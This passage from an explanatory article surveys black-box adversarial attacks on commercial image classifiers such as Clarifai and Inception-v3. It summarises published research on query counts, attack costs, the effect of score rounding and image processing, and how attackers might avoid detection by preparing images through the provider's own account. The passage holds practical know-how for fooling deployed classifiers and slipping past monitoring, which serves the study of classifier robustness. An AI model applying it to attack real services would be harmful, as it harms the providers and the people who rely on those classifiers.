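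### Rounded scores and altered images

Rounding the scores would have made the Clarifai attack harder. If a two-category model reports two decimals, a score of 0.50 means the gap between the logits is within 0.02 of zero, 0.99 means it is between about 4.2 and 5.3, and 1.00 means it is larger than that. The attacker therefore learns least from the scores at the start of the attack, when the model is most confident.

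Bhagoji and colleagues tested the effect of rounding scores on their own MNIST network. With scores rounded to two decimals and a difference step of 0.01, their single-step attack on the logit loss found no adversarial examples. A step of 1, the whole range of a pixel, raised its success rate to 7 per cent. The best result, 28 per cent, came from an iterative attack that used cross-entropy as its loss and moved pixels in groups of 100, also with a step of 1. They knew of no service that rounded its scores this way, and they warned that rounding could inconvenience customers who process the scores further.

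A service may also store the image in 8 bits, and the rounding would erase ZOO's difference step. The Clarifai attack avoided this by moving pixels a whole level at a time. The laboratory version of NES moves a typical pixel by only 0.001, about a quarter of a level, but its random changes vary in size. If the original image is 8-bit, about 5 per cent of the inputs would move far enough to round to a different level. On a large photograph that is over 10,000 inputs, so the loss could still change.

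Resizing, cropping or recompression can also undo an attack. An attacker who expects such processing can average the loss over many altered copies of the image, but this takes more queries. Ilyas and colleagues did this for rotations of up to 30 degrees on Inception-v3. Their ten images produced the target label in 95.7 per cent of random rotations, but took an average of 3.78 million queries each. The average was 24,780 without rotations and with a smaller limit on the change to the image.

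### Price, time and monitoring

Ilyas and colleagues quote a price of $2.40 per thousand queries, which was Clarifai's minimum in 2018 after 2,500 free predictions. The next table applies this price to several attacks, ignoring the free predictions. The times assume that queries are sent one at a time and take 0.3 seconds each, based on the 200 queries a minute in the Clarifai test. All prices and times are calculated rather than measured.

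| Attack | Queries | Price at 2018 rate | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grouped differences on Clarifai, mean | 228 | $0.55 | 1 minute |
| NES, all scores, median | 11,550 | $28 | 1 hour |
| NES, top score only, median | 49,624 | $119 | 4 hours |
| ZOO on Inception-v3, untargeted, maximum | 384,000 | $922 | 32 hours |
| ZOO on Inception-v3, random targets, mean | 2,226,405 | $5,343 | 8 days |
| NES, top label only, median | 2,700,000 | $6,480 | 9 days |
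| ZOO, bagel to grand piano, full run | 5,120,000 | $12,288 | 18 days |

Prices may have changed a good deal since then, but the ratios between the rows don't depend on the rate. An attack that uses as many queries as ZOO costs hundreds or thousands of dollars per image, while the grouped attack costs less than a dollar. However, the ZOO attacks with random targets had a harder task, because they had to reach one particular class out of a thousand, while the Clarifai attackers only had to push an image across the boundary between two categories.

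Sending queries in parallel would shorten these times unless the service limits their rate. Suya and colleagues also count the risk of detection among the drawbacks of each query. An attacker who estimates gradients sends long runs of nearly identical images, which ordinary customers have little reason to do. A provider might notice 384,000 variations on one photograph more easily than 228. Neither team reports whether the service reacted to its queries.

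The target website may never receive those queries. Bhagoji and colleagues point out that many companies use classifiers hosted by a provider such as Clarifai. An attacker can open an account with the same provider, prepare the image by querying the classifier there, and upload only the finished version to the website. Only the provider can then detect the queries.

### Which access is realistic

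ZOO assumes that the attacker sees the score for every class, and Clarifai's two-category model is a favourable case for that assumption. Services with more classes have less reason to return every score. Suya and colleagues note that Google's labels come from a list of tens of thousands and that Clarifai's models return scores for at most 200 classes.

This hardly matters for untargeted attacks, but for targeted ones, missing scores can change which method works best.

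Suya and colleagues showed this by adapting Square Attack to a classifier that returns only the top label and its score. Like Ilyas and colleagues, they started from an image of the target class and gradually moved it towards the original. They allowed up to 100,000 queries per image, and their version clearly beat NES as the number of queries grew. But SignFlip, which uses only the label, did better than both over most of the range. An attacker who sees the score can also run any label-only attack, so this result probably reflects how little researchers have worked on attacks that use partial scores.

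A full set of scores still gives an attacker a large advantage. Suya and colleagues report that, with 10,000 queries, the best label-only attack succeeded 20 per cent of the time and the best full-score attack nearly 100 per cent. Rankings based on full scores are therefore of little use for predicting how well targeted attacks will work on a service that returns only a few scores.

Access to similar networks also changes the ranking of attacks. Square Attack on its own needed 2,317 queries on average, against 1,242 for ODS-RGF, a newer hybrid that already used such networks. When Suya and colleagues attacked four substitute networks first and used Square Attack only on the images that failed to transfer, its average fell to 117.

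That saving depends on having substitutes that resemble the target. A company's training data is usually secret, so a more realistic attacker has plenty of images from the internet but few that match the service's training data. Suya and colleagues found no published attacks designed for this situation. In an earlier test cited by Ilyas and colleagues, Liu and co-authors made targeted images on several local networks, and only 18 per cent of them worked when sent to Clarifai without any preparatory queries.

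The best attack also depends on whether queries or computing time are scarce. Suya and colleagues compared two label-only attacks on Inception-v3. BayesOpt, which builds a statistical model to choose each query, succeeded more often when queries were few, but RayS, which needs very little computation, succeeded more often when both had the same running time. An attacker who pays a service for each image would have reason to prefer BayesOpt, while someone with unlimited access to an encrypted model on their own device would do better with RayS.
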